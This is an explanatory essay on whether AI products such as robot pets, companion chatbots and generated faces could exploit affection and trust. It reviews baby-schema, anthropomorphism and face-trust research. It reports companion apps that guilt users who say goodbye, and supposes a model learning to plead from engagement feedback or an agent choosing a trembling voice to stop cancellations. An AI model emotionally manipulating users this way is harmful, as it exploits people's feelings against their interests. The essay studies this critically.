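# Could AI systems exploit human affection through appearance, voice and expression?

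## What would it mean for an AI system to exploit affection?

People grow fond of many things that cannot return the feeling, including dolls, cars and robot vacuum cleaners. Companies now sell AI products with faces, voices and gestures that encourage this fondness, such as robot pets, animated assistants and companion chatbots (programs that people use as a friend, partner or confidant). Exploiting this fondness means triggering it to gain something at the person's expense.

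For example, a home robot might have large eyes on a screen and a childlike voice. Its owner, who pays a monthly fee, has been using it less and opens the app to cancel. The robot widens its eyes, tilts its head, and asks her in a small voice to please not cancel. She closes the app and keeps paying.

This counts as exploitation only if four conditions hold. First, there must be a cue, a feature that people can see or hear and respond to, such as the eyes, the voice and the tilt of the head in this case. Second, the cue must produce a feeling, perhaps tenderness or guilt. Third, the feeling must change what the owner does. Fourth, someone must gain from that change at her expense, here the company that collects the fee. Each condition needs its own evidence. A survey in which people call a robot adorable supports the second condition, but it doesn't show whether any of them would pay more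 because of that feeling.

The scene is invented, but much of the equipment is on sale. Davis (2026), in *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review*, described two weeks with a $700 bear-like robot that has bright screens for eyes and a camera in its nose. It coos when someone rubs the right spot. Its maker, SwitchBot, includes a 15-day free trial, after which a robot without a paid plan enters "Sleep Mode" and stops its daily operation and communication. According to another SwitchBot support page, the robot closes its eyes when the plan lapses. Davis reported that the robot made his child cry, that he ended up talking with her about mortality, and that it was "totally useless without a subscription".

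The evidence does not show that the closing eyes are a sales device. SwitchBot gives an ordinary reason for the fee, which is that the robot's conversation, long-term memory and diary all depend on AI services that cost money to run and develop. The eyes have to show something when the robot loses its software, and closing them is arguably kinder than leaving two blank screens. To call this exploitation, we would need to know whether the sleeping face persuades owners to renew when they would otherwise have stopped, and one family's tears are not enough evidence of that.

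Some AI companion apps plead with users who say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies to goodbye messages, 200 from each of six apps, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. These included ignoring the goodbye, pressing for an answer, and implying that the chatbot would be hurt if the user left. GPT wrote the user's side of these conversations, so the replies are evidence only about the cue, not about its effects.

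The chain can break at any point. When the Kata robot rolled up to Davis's desk and raised its arms to be picked up, Davis would look down and whisper "No." A strong feeling may also benefit nobody. In TRT World's *When a robot dies, are you sad?*, a Texan named Christal White recalled hearing Jibo, a foot-tall robot with a round screen for a face, announce that its servers would shut down. She had found it annoying for some time, but she said, "My heart broke." The company behind Jibo was collapsing and gained nothing from her grief.

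The gain "at someone's expense" is the hardest part to judge, because an owner may be glad to pay for something she enjoys. An essay at Lit Hub gives both sides. Attachment to companion robots "does lend itself to certain exploitative business models", yet an economist might reply that if people will pay to keep a robot running, companies ought to charge for it. The economist's reply is good when the fee buys company that the owner values. It is much weaker when the seller produced the distress that she is paying to end. Nor does the gain have to be money. Woodrow Hartzog, who studies human-robot interaction and spoke to the writers of Stanford CIS's *These are the ways robots deceive us*, pointed out that a robot in the home can build up a far more detailed picture of what appeals to people than a website can. For him the key question is "whom does the robot serve". (Philosophers dispute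 where appealing design becomes manipulation, roughly influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement.)

### How a cue comes apart from what it signals

Large eyes in a small round face usually mean a young creature. They are part of what the ethologist Konrad Lorenz called the baby schema, a set of infant-like features said to prompt care. For most of human history the cue was fairly reliable, because an animal with an infant's face was almost always an infant or only slightly older.

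On one account of begging in young birds, a chick's loud calls are a reliable sign of hunger because calling uses energy and may attract predators, and a well-fed chick has less reason to accept either. Without that effort and risk, the calls might no longer be reliable. A screen can display eyes of any size without either, and can do so just as easily when the machine is asking for its owner's card details as when it needs help or charging.

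Some of these detached cues are still informative. Davis noticed that the Kata robot's eyelids droop when its battery runs low. Drooping lids normally mean an animal is tired, and although the robot isn't, its owner learns something true and useful. A robot whose eyes follow a person around the room is more doubtful, since its gaze suggests interest when the software may only be tracking a face. The pleading robot is worse still, because its widened eyes suggest a creature in need when they signal only that a payment is about to stop.

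A cue that takes no effort to produce is also easy to exaggerate. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen used the term "supernormal stimulus" for an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. In his experiments, birds preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs rather than their own. He and A. C. Perdeck also found that herring gull chicks, which peck at a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The rod looks nothing like a gull to a human, but the chicks were responding to a few features, such as redness and contrast, and they pecked more when those features were exaggerated.

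If human responses work at all like this, a designer doesn't need to copy a baby or a puppy faithfully, and two large ovals on a screen might be enough. But human responses may not work this way. Writers have extended Tinbergen's idea to junk food and pornography largely by analogy, and a robot's owner, unlike a gull chick, knows that it is a robot.

Birds also provide an example with all four links. A cuckoo lays its egg in another species' nest, the chick opens its mouth and begs, and the host parents feed it while their own young suffer. The begging spread because chicks that begged successfully survived, not because any cuckoo planned it. Exploitation can therefore arise without an exploiter who understands it, which matters once software companies start keeping whatever works.

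### Why people respond to a machine they know is a machine

If asked, the owner in the opening case would say that her robot has no feelings. One explanation for her hesitation is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings, intentions or character to something that is not human. In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo set out the standard psychological account, which proposes three factors to explain why people do this at some times and not at others.

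One factor that leads people to see things as human is elicited agent knowledge. People know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, and anything that resembles a human brings that knowledge to mind. According to a Chicago Booth account of Epley's work, giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough. A second factor, effectance motivation, is the wish to understand and predict what something will do. An owner who can't explain a machine's behavior may decide that "it wants attention". A third, sociality motivation, is the desire for social contact, which makes lonely people more inclined to see an object as a companion.

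Together, these factors roughly suggest that the pleading robot would be most effective if it had a face and a voice, were a little unpredictable, and lived with someone who lacks company. This is of obvious commercial interest. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* applies the three factors to on-screen AI characters and examines how loneliness and perceived cues relate to older people's intention to buy. People who intend to buy may not do so, and an association between the cues and that intention does not show that the cues caused it.

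Anthropomorphism matters to the rest of the chain because people feel they owe something to a thing they believe has a mind. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, argued that seeing an agent as humanlike bears on whether it can exert social influence and whether it deserves moral care. The pleading robot relies on both effects. Jonathan Gratch, who studies virtual humans at the University of Southern California, made a similar point to TRT World, saying that once people feel that something has emotion, it "merits protection from harm".

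It is tempting to treat all this as a property of the robot. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, warn against that. Humanlikeness, in their terms, is what the designer put in; anthropomorphism is what the observer concludes. They imagine a robot with humanlike eyes that backs away when a person approaches. One observer decides that it is frightened, another that it is politely making room. A third, who knows something about robots, may see that the eyes do nothing for the machine's vision and are there for the benefit of people. (The Kata robot is a neat example, since it sees through its nose.)

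Phillips and de Visser describe humanlike designs that don't lead anyone to attribute human qualities to them, and plain machines that do. Robot vacuum cleaners are an example of such plain machines. Banino (2026) notes in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* that owners have named, decorated and mourned them. An owner's attachment alone is therefore poor evidence that anyone set out to create it.

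An older line of research explains the owner's hesitation differently. In the 1990s the Stanford communication professors Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who wrote *The Media Equation*, claimed that people treat even ordinary computers, with no face or fur, as social actors. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". Subjects in these experiments applied gender stereotypes to the machines, were polite to them and returned their favours. They also judged a television set described as a specialist to have better content than one described as a generalist.

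Nass and Moon also held that anthropomorphism could not explain these results. In their view, people have learned social habits so well that they apply them to a computer without believing it has feelings, much as someone might say "sorry" to a door.

The disagreement affects whether it would help to remind the woman that the robot feels nothing. A clear reminder should help if she hesitates because some part of her thinks the robot will suffer. But if she already knows it won't, and hesitates because it feels wrong to walk out on a small voice saying please, the reminder may change very little. The same person could hesitate for either reason on different days.

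### Four routes to the same plea

The robot's plea might have come about in four ways, and an owner listening to it could not tell them apart.

A designer may have chosen the cue. Evidence for this route is the easiest to find, because designers talk about their aims and the results can be examined. Colin Angle, the former head of iRobot, unveiled a furry robot called the Familiar in May 2026, and Banino quotes him as saying that the next era of robotics is about machines that can "build and sustain human connection". Phillips and de Visser treat humanlike features as settings that a designer can turn up or down. They suggest that designers of hospital robots might leave out facial cues that lead patients to mistake a robot for a moral decision-maker. A stated wish to create attachment shows that the designer intended both the cue and the feeling, but it doesn't prove a wish to abuse that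 attachment.

Or a company may have kept whichever version raised engagement, its measure of how much and how often people use the product. Suppose a firm tries two voices, finds that owners of the whimpering model cancel less, and ships that one. Nobody involved needs to have intended the whimper as a plea, or even to have listened to it, just as the cuckoo needs no intention. The best evidence of this would be the firm's own test records, which outsiders seldom see.

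Sharp's palm-sized robot Poketomo is a partial example. Tokyo Weekender's *Japan’s Latest AI Companion Robot Refuses To Validate You* reports that the first model was sweet-tempered, and that customer feedback showed people soon tired of a robot that agreed with everything they said. Sharp's second model has an aloof personality that softens over weeks of daily use, so that the owner seems to have earned its affection. It will cost ¥49,500, plus a monthly fee from ¥495. The example is partial because people, rather than an automatic selection process, used the feedback to redesign the robot. It also suggests that user response doesn't always favour the sweetest character, since a robot that makes its owner work for affection may hold her attention longer.

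A model may have learned from feedback to plead with users. Developers can train a language model by adjusting it towards replies that users rated highly or that kept them talking. If sad replies keep people talking, the model will produce more of them, even if no instruction mentions sadness. To show that this happened, a researcher would need to compare the model before and after training and vary what the training rewards, because the finished product's behaviour alone doesn't show how the model learned it.

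Finally, an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal, may have chosen the plea as a means. If its goal is to reduce cancellations and it controls the robot's face and voice, it might work out that this owner gives in to a trembling voice. This is a stronger claim than saying that the system learned from feedback, because the system must in some sense predict her response and choose the cue for that reason. A researcher would want to see the plea in the agent's plan, or see it disappear when it no longer served the goal. Researchers can get that kind of evidence from staged tests, but not from a robot on a shop shelf.

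When a user says goodbye to a companion app, for example, a clingy reply might come from a character description that somebody wrote, from a version that beat others in a comparison, or from training on users' reactions. The words on the screen would be the same in each case, but the remedy would differ. A company can delete a scripted plea in an afternoon, but one the model learned is likely to return after the next round of training unless the company changes what it rewards.

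## Which features make people feel protective?

The pleading robot's wide eyes help its maker only if wide eyes affect people. Those who think they do usually cite a paper that Konrad Lorenz published in German in 1943. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, translated the relevant passages and found that later researchers often describe them inaccurately.

Lorenz listed seven characteristics: a large, thick head; a skull that dominates the face, with a domed forehead; large eyes below the middle of the head; short, thick limbs with large hands and feet; a rounded body; a soft, elastic surface; and round, protruding cheeks. He later added clumsy movement. Most modern definitions include a small nose and mouth, which his text doesn't mention, although the heads in his well-known drawing have them. In that drawing, Lorenz contrasted animals that people find lovable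 with animals that they don't, whatever their age. One pair is a child and a man, but the others are adult animals of different kinds, such as a robin and a golden oriole, or a Pekinese and a hound. People tend to misread the drawing as a comparison of young and adult animals.

Lorenz explained the effect with the innate releasing mechanism, an idea he and Tinbergen had developed in the 1930s. On this theory, an animal is born with a mechanism that responds to a few features and triggers a fixed action pattern, a behaviour that runs in much the same way every time. A gull chick pecking at a red rod is a standard example. Lorenz thought that a small child's features produce a very specific feeling in people and an urge to act as a parent would. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* gives the example of taking a child into one's arms. He also thought that the features add up, so a young animal is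 cute in proportion to how many it has and how effective they are.

This theory contains a modest claim, that certain features make people feel tender, and a much bolder one, that the response is inborn and releases an act of care. Lorenz described what he saw in children, dolls and animals, but he had tested neither claim. He suggested that experiments might one day find the best ratio of head to body.

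### Putting a number on a baby's face

Early experiments used line drawings, which leave open whether people respond the same way to real babies. *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009) used altered photographs of babies instead.

They took six measures from each of 40 infants aged 7 to 13 months. One was the width of the face, with the length of the head held constant. The other five were proportions:

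- forehead length to face length
- eye width to face width
- nose length to head length
- nose width to face width
- mouth width to face width

A wide face, a long forehead and wide eyes raised the baby schema score, and a large nose or mouth lowered it. The researchers expressed each of six measures as a number of standard deviations from the average infant (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average), then averaged them into one score. The average eye was 18.5% as wide as the face, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, so an eye at 19.4% scores +1. A nose one standard deviation narrower than average also scores +1.

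The researchers used morphing software to make a high and a low version of 17 of the infants' faces. The high versions scored +1.0 on average and the low ones −1.1. Every measure stayed within two standard deviations of the average, so the faces still looked like ordinary babies. That makes the result more believable, but it also means the experiment did not test a supernormal stimulus like Tinbergen's giant blue eggs.

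The raters were 106 undergraduates in Philadelphia, after 16 others were excluded, mostly for drug use. Sixty-two of them rated how cute each infant was, and the other 44 rated how much each infant made them want to take care of it. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 5 and saw each face for four seconds.

Both ratings rose with baby schema. Glocker and colleagues reported test statistics rather than standardised effect sizes, but dividing their t values by the square root of the group size gives a rough estimate. Between the low and high versions, the stated wish to take care of the infant rose by about 1.4 standard deviations for women and 1.1 for men, which are very large effects by the usual conventions in psychology. They look larger partly because each person compared versions of the same baby, which removes most of the other differences that make one child more appealing than another.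 The students also knew that they would see each infant in several versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing.

Men and women gave similar cuteness ratings, but only women reliably wanted to look after the high versions more than the unaltered ones. Both sexes were less drawn to the low versions. Other studies have found different patterns. *Female and male responses to cuteness, age and emotion in infant faces* (2010) reported that men and women differed in their ability to tell cuteness cues apart. The task probably matters, since men worked as hard as women when they could press a key to keep a cute baby's face on the screen.

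Glocker and colleagues left out chubby cheeks and the curve of the forehead because they had no good way to measure them from photographs. This gap matters because Lorenz thought a child's head would lose much of its cuteness without the cheeks.

The features also don't simply add up as he supposed. Kawaguchi and Waller cite several studies in which eye size alone had little to do with cuteness, and others in which the face as a whole mattered more than its individual parts. One group used ratings to identify which features mattered, and found that the cuter infants had wider foreheads, smaller chins, rounder features and bigger smiles. So two large ovals on a screen may not be enough after all. But the face doesn't have to be real. *Isn't It Cute* describes an experiment in which 57 people saw the fronts of cars altered to fit the baby schema, for instance with larger headlights. They responded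 more warmly to these than to the originals, in both their ratings and their facial muscle activity, and the response persisted on a second viewing.

### Attention, and what happens in the brain

Ratings are slow and deliberate, and people may give the answer that seems polite, but attention is harder to fake. In an experiment by Tobias Brosch and colleagues, which Kawaguchi and Waller review, adults saw an infant's face and an adult's face side by side, followed by a target. They reacted faster when the target appeared on the infant's side, but only in one half of the visual field. Several other studies have similarly found that infants draw attention.

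Morten Kringelbach and colleagues looked for the response in the brain with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from one millisecond to the next. In 2008 they reported a "specific and rapid neural signature" for infant faces in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in reward. The speed of the response doesn't show that it is instinctive, because reading is learned and practised readers also recognise words in a fraction of a second.

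These results are also limited because they compare babies with adults. A designer deciding whether to give a robot a higher forehead needs a comparison between more and less infant-like versions of the same face. Kawaguchi and Waller complain that researchers use the term "baby schema" for both comparisons, and then treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), in *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, made the second kind of comparison. They showed the altered photographs to 16 childless women aged 20 to 28 in a scanner. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region linked to the anticipation of reward, was higher for the high versions than for the unaltered or low ones. It did not differ reliably between the unaltered and low versions. Glocker and colleagues interpreted the activity as a drive towards caretaking.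 It might equally mean that the women enjoyed looking, since the same region is active when people cooperate or give to charity.

In two studies, however, another research group found no difference in brain response between the high and low baby-schema versions. The group suggested the women's experience as mothers might explain the different results, but Kawaguchi and Waller note that nobody has yet shown that being a parent changes the response to baby schema.

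### Children, dogs and cats

If the response is inborn, it should appear early. *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues, 2014) applied Glocker's method to the faces of adults, infants, dogs, puppies, cats and kittens, and tested British children aged 3 to 6.

Fifty children saw a more babyish and a less babyish version of the same face side by side for six seconds while an eye-tracker followed their gaze. On average, they looked longer at the more babyish version, regardless of species. They didn't look at it more often, and most of the effect came from adult faces. The children showed no reliable preference with infants, puppies or kittens. Borgi and colleagues admit that the children may simply have found a grown man with a baby's proportions odd.

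In a second experiment, 32 other children and 58 adults rated the cuteness of single faces from 1 to 5. Overall, they rated the versions with high baby schema slightly cuter. Children gave the high versions of human infants 3.5 and the low versions 3.2, while adults gave them 3.6 and 3.0. But children rated the two versions of adult dogs the same, and adults slightly preferred the low versions of kittens. When the faces appeared one at a time, the children didn't look at the high versions for longer than the low ones, though they spent a larger share of the time on the eyes.

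In Borgi's measurements of the original photographs, kittens' eyes were slightly smaller relative to face width than adult cats' eyes, and puppies' eyes were about the same as adult dogs'. Enlarging a kitten's eyes therefore makes it look more like a human baby but less like a kitten. If people find the result appealing, they are probably applying a human pattern to an animal. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* supports this by showing that a baby seems less cute after people have spent a while looking at either cute babies or cute puppies. People therefore seem to use the same mechanism to judge how cute babies and puppies are.

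### Do cute pictures make people more careful?

Gary Sherman, Jonathan Haidt and James Coan tested whether tender feelings affect behaviour using the children's game *Operation*, in which players use tweezers to lift small plastic parts out of a patient without touching the sides. People did better after a slide show of puppies and kittens than after one of adult dogs and cats. They proposed that the tenderness people felt had made their movements gentler.

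*The Power of Kawaii* (Nittono, Fukushima and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment with 48 Japanese students and a similar game, and this time recorded how long people took. (*Kawaii* is Japanese for "cute".) Scores rose by 44% after pictures of baby animals and by 12% after pictures of adult ones. The baby-animal group also slowed down by 12%, which suggests they were taking more care.

A game about treating a patient might bring nursing to mind, so Nittono and colleagues then gave 48 other students a timed task unrelated to care, counting a given digit in grids of numbers. Scores rose by about 16% after the students saw pictures of baby animals, but hardly rose after pictures of adult animals or pleasant food. This time the students improved by working faster, which gentle handling can't explain. A generally good mood can't explain the improvement either, because the students had rated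 the food as more pleasant than the animals. After a third experiment, the researchers concluded that cute pictures narrow attention.

Ziv and Fox's (2022) *Viewing Cute Images Does Not Affect Performance of Computerized Reaction Time Tasks* did not find the effect. All 98 people, recruited online, improved with practice, but those who had seen baby animals improved no more than those who had seen adult animals. The study differed from the *Operation* experiments because its tasks involved pressing keys quickly, and its two sets of pictures differed only modestly in rated cuteness (4.1 against 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 5). Still, it was larger than the earlier experiments, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, which left less room for flexible analysis. If cute pictures sharpen attention in general, some benefit should have appeared.

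Even if the effect is real, lifting out a plastic bone more carefully is quite different from protecting the kitten in the picture.

### How much of the response is inborn?

Scientists still call baby schema an innate releasing mechanism, as in *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*. Archer (2010) cites objections from Daniel Lehrman and Robert Hinde, whose criticisms of classical ethology go back to the 1950s. Lehrman objected that calling a behaviour "innate" rules out learning as its cause but doesn't explain how the behaviour develops.

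The developmental evidence is mixed. Glocker and colleagues cite a report that babies respond to baby schema at four months. But when other researchers showed babies of three and a half and six months an infant's face beside an adult's, they looked longer at the adult's. One study found that children aged 7 to 10 already prefer pictures of infants, while another found that the preference appears only at 13 or 14 in girls and two years later in boys. The children in Borgi's study fall between the babies and these older children in age, but by the age of three a British child has seen many teddy bears and cartoons, which may have shaped their responses.

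The evidence hardest to reconcile with a fixed mechanism comes from Takamatsu, Kusumi and Nittono (2023), in *Personality descriptions influence perceived cuteness of children and nurturing motivation toward them*. In the study, 72 Japanese women rated the cuteness of children aged 3 or 4 from photographs, on a ten-point scale. Later they saw the same faces again, some with a short description, such as a child trying to cheer up a crying friend or eating all the snacks meant for sharing with his brother. Flattering descriptions raised the cuteness ratings by 1.1 points, and unflattering ones lowered them by 2.2. The women also found the children described as badly behaved less infantile, and were less inclined to say "I want to protect the child".

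In a follow-up with 107 women, the benefit of a good description had faded after a week, but the damage from a bad one remained, even for the prettiest children. Takamatsu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the women may have guessed what answer the researchers expected. But the changes are large, and a mechanism that responded only to a few visible features could not take account of the snacks.

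Familiarity also matters. Pet owners in Borgi's study responded more strongly to the difference between high and low versions, and Takamatsu and colleagues cite work in which adults came to see infants as cuter after repeated pleasant interactions with them. It is hard to say whether owning a pet causes the stronger response, since people who respond strongly to cute animals are presumably more likely to get one.

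Culture is the hardest influence to isolate. *Neural systems and hormones mediating attraction to infant and child faces* describes infant faces as powerful stimuli across cultures, and the experiments in Philadelphia, Lincoln and Hiroshima had broadly similar results. But companies sell cute characters such as *Hello Kitty* in all three places, so shared exposure to them could partly explain the similarity. Glocker and colleagues said their brain study could not separate the effects of evolution from those of culture.

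Kawaguchi and Waller found less evidence from other species than the evolutionary explanation would suggest. The infants of five great ape species, including humans, share large, low-set eyes and rounder faces, partly because the eyes and brain grow earlier than the rest of the head. But Kawaguchi and Waller knew of no study that had tested whether these features prompt other apes to care for infants. Chimpanzees seem to rely more on the colour of an infant's face than on its shape. Strong sensitivity to these proportions may be unique to humans, whose babies need an unusual amount of care.

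Nearly all of these results would fit a built-in tendency to feel protective that experience can strengthen, weaken or override, so they don't show that the response is wholly learned. If there is such a tendency, designers could still use it, and a product's backstory and behaviour can matter as much as its eyes.

### From wanting to help to helping

Lorenz's bolder claim was about how people act, and the evidence for it is thin. The experiments give good support for higher cuteness ratings and a stronger stated wish to provide care, and reasonable support for an effect on attention. But participants sat at a screen or a table with nobody to look after, and they could say "would very much like to take care of" without having to do anything.

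Most studies of real care are correlational. Judith Langlois and colleagues found that mothers of more attractive infants were more affectionate and playful, while mothers of less attractive infants tended towards routine care. In another study, premature babies whom nurses rated as more attractive did better in hospital. Either result could arise even if the baby's face had no effect on the carer, since a healthier baby may both look better and be easier to play with. A field experiment by Caroline Keating and colleagues comes closer to testing cause. Strangers who found lost résumés gave more help when the photograph had enlarged eyes and lips. The experiment measured what people did, but the help was minor and the photographs showed adults.

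Takamatsu and colleagues point out that children under three, who should benefit most from baby schema, are also the most vulnerable to violence at home. Very young children are easier to injure and spend more time at home, so their faces may still have some protective effect. But their vulnerability is very hard to reconcile with a mechanism that makes adults care for them automatically.

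## Which faces and voices do people trust?

A company selling insurance or investment advice needs a face that people trust, and has little use for one that people want to look after. Many AI products now have human-looking faces and human-sounding voices. People seem to react to these as they do to strangers, forming quick judgements of character, called trait impressions, from a face or voice alone.

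In 2006, Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov published the best-known experiment on how quickly people make these judgements. They showed people photographs of strangers for as little as a tenth of a second. Judgements of trustworthiness and other traits after that glimpse closely matched those made with no time limit, and a longer look mainly made people more confident. Li and Liu (2021), in *The Nonlinear and Gender-Related Relationships of Face Attractiveness and Typicality*, cite later work in which a twentieth of a second was enough.

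People also tend to agree about who looks trustworthy. In Li and Liu's own experiment, 40 young adults rated the trustworthiness of men's faces from 1 to 7. Their agreement score (Cronbach's alpha) was at least 0.98 out of a possible 1, but it describes the average of 40 people, which hides individual disagreement. Li and Liu's other figures imply that one person's ratings correlated at roughly 0.75 with the average of everyone else's. Agreement was probably also easier than usual because most of the pictures were distorted versions of the same 20 faces.

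In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012) note that research finds limited value in judging character from a face, though some studies disagree. Todorov and Porter (2014) reported that different photographs of the same person leave different impressions. A person's honesty doesn't change between two photographs, so some of the impression must come from the picture. People still act on these impressions. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which people thought untrustworthy-looking people were more likely to have committed a crime, and were quicker to convict them.

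A generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so a viewer's impression of it can't be right or wrong about anyone. The viewer needs to judge the honesty of whoever is using the picture, but the face gives no information about them.

### Babyish features, smiles and gaze

The psychologist Leslie Zebrowitz traced one group of impressions to the baby schema. People tend to see adults with round faces, large eyes and small chins as warm and honest, but also as naive, weak and less competent. Zebrowitz explains this as overgeneralisation. Babies really are harmless and helpless, and people respond readily to babyish features even in adults because failing to respond to a baby could be disastrous, while misjudging an adult is a much less serious mistake.

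If she is right, a babyish face suits a companion robot, which people don't rely on for expertise. On a virtual doctor or financial adviser, the same features might persuade people that the adviser means well but make them doubt its expertise.

Expressions may work in a similar way. Rezlescu and colleagues used faces from a computer model, built by Nikolaas Oosterhof and Todorov, that changes a face's shape to make it look more or less trustworthy. The faces all had neutral expressions, but when people had to rate them from 1 (angry) to 7 (happy), the trustworthy-looking versions averaged 5.9 and the untrustworthy-looking ones 3.6. The resemblance to these emotions is faint, since people in another study, who could also answer "neutral", saw such faces as neutral. Still, a face may look trustworthy partly because it looks slightly pleased at rest. People also trust smiling faces more, and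 a designer can add a smile to any avatar.

There is less evidence on gaze. The computer model turned the eyes of some trustworthy faces slightly upward and those of some untrustworthy faces slightly downward, which might have explained why people preferred the trustworthy ones. In their last experiment, Rezlescu and colleagues made every face look straight ahead, and the preference was almost as strong as before, so gaze doesn't explain their result. It could still matter elsewhere. Experiments with still pictures can't test the effects of an animated avatar, for example one that keeps eye contact while asking for someone's bank details.

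### Generated faces

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, tested pictures from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one neural network makes pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Training continues until the second network can no longer do so.

Nightingale and Farid matched 400 generated faces with 400 real ones of similar age, race, gender and overall appearance. When 315 people judged whether faces from this set were real, they were right 48.2% of the time, slightly below chance. Another 219 people, who received training and feedback, were right only 59.0% of the time.

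A further 223 people rated the trustworthiness of faces from the same set on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*, the generated faces scored 7.7% higher on average. Scientific American reported averages of 4.82 for the generated faces and 4.48 for the real ones, a difference of about a third of a point. Nightingale told the magazine that she and Farid had expected the generated faces to seem less trustworthy. Smiles can't explain the result, because more of the real faces were smiling (65.5%, compared with 58.8% of the generated ones).

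In *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (2026), Alexis McGuire, Nightingale, Farid and others extended the comparison to faces from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Participants rated 96 faces on the same seven-point scale. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* gives average ratings of 4.03 for real faces, 4.36 for GAN faces and 4.70 for diffusion faces.

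The real and GAN faces came from the same collection as in 2022. Both kinds scored almost half a point lower this time, but the gap between them barely changed, at 0.33 points compared with 0.34 in 2022. The preference therefore seems to hold across different groups of raters, though it is less clear whether it would hold for a different collection of faces. The scores themselves evidently depend on who is rating and what else they are shown.

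A separate group of 169 people judged which of the faces were real, and got 58.4% right. They found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces, although the other group trusted the diffusion faces more. McGuire suggested that people might judge realism and trustworthiness through different psychological mechanisms. If so, making fakes easier to spot would not necessarily make them less appealing. But different people made the two judgements, so the experiment doesn't show that someone who recognises a fake still trusts it.

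*Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (Long, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in a more everyday setting. Its 817 American participants saw either professional photographs or AI-generated headshots of the same people. They thought the AI pictures were of higher quality, but on average they did not trust the people in them any more. A label disclosing the use of AI made no reliable difference to trust either, although participants who said they knew little about AI tended to rate both the labelled picture and the person in it lower.

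These results are compatible with the Lancaster ones. A generator can give an invented person any face, but a headshot of a real man has to keep his own. The advantage may come from the kind of face that generators tend to invent. If so, running an ordinary photograph through AI would help a fraudster very little.

### Does averageness explain it?

Nightingale and Farid suggested that people trust generated faces because they are closer to the average face. Such faces look typical and so feel familiar, and people tend to trust what feels familiar. This explanation is plausible because a GAN makes each face from a list of numbers, and its users often keep those numbers close to their averages to get cleaner, though less varied, pictures.

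Li and Liu tested the link between averageness and trust by blending photographs of 100 men into one average face, then altering 20 of the original faces in small steps towards the average and beyond it. Across all 20 faces, trust peaked almost exactly at the average. But for the man who originally looked most trustworthy, it peaked about 31% of the way from the average face back to his own. Some departures from the average evidently make a face look more trustworthy than the average face does.

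In *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (2026), Ivory and Nightingale measured the 1,200 real, GAN and diffusion faces from which McGuire's team had taken its sample. They used software to mark 478 points on each face, then calculated how far those points were from the same points on an average real face of the same gender and race. The generated faces were closer to the average than the real ones.

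They then divided the faces into 24 groups by source, gender and race, and checked whether the more average faces in each group earned more trust. The more average faces earned more trust in 10 groups and less trust in one, real East Asian men. The other 13 groups showed no reliable relationship, including every group of generated East Asian faces. The positive relationship was strongest for GAN faces of White women, whose trust ratings rose by 0.66 points for each standard deviation of averageness.

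Averageness also doesn't explain why people trusted diffusion faces more than GAN faces. The two kinds were about equally average in the position of the eyes and mouth, but diffusion faces scored a third of a point higher for trust. That gap is as large as the one between GAN faces and real faces.

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 people how much each face would stand out in a crowd. Participants rated the diffusion-generated faces, taken from McGuire's study, as more distinctive than the real ones. A face can therefore have average proportions without looking ordinary.

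People may trust the diffusion faces because they look like studio photographs, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation. McGuire's team made the faces with Adobe Firefly, which was trained on Adobe's stock photographs and other openly licensed pictures. Stock photographs often show well-lit people who are paid to look pleasant. Ivory and Nightingale's measurements also left out hair, clothing and background, which the raters could see. If the studio look is what people trust, the effect is due more to Adobe's picture library than to diffusion models.

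### Mistaking a generated face for a real one

A generated face can also be more convincing than a photograph. For *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues showed 124 White American adults 100 White faces each, half of them generated by StyleGAN2. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. Miller and colleagues call this hyperrealism. They found the same pattern, but only for White faces, when they reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's data. They think this is because about 69% of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were White.

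To find out what misled people, the study had 610 others rate the same faces on 14 qualities, without mentioning AI. Faces passed for human when they looked well proportioned and familiar and had eyes that seemed alive. Eye contact made no difference. Generated faces scored higher than real ones for proportion and familiarity, so people who relied on those qualities picked the wrong faces. A computer program using the same human ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly, which suggests that the pictures contained enough information to tell them apart but people misread it.

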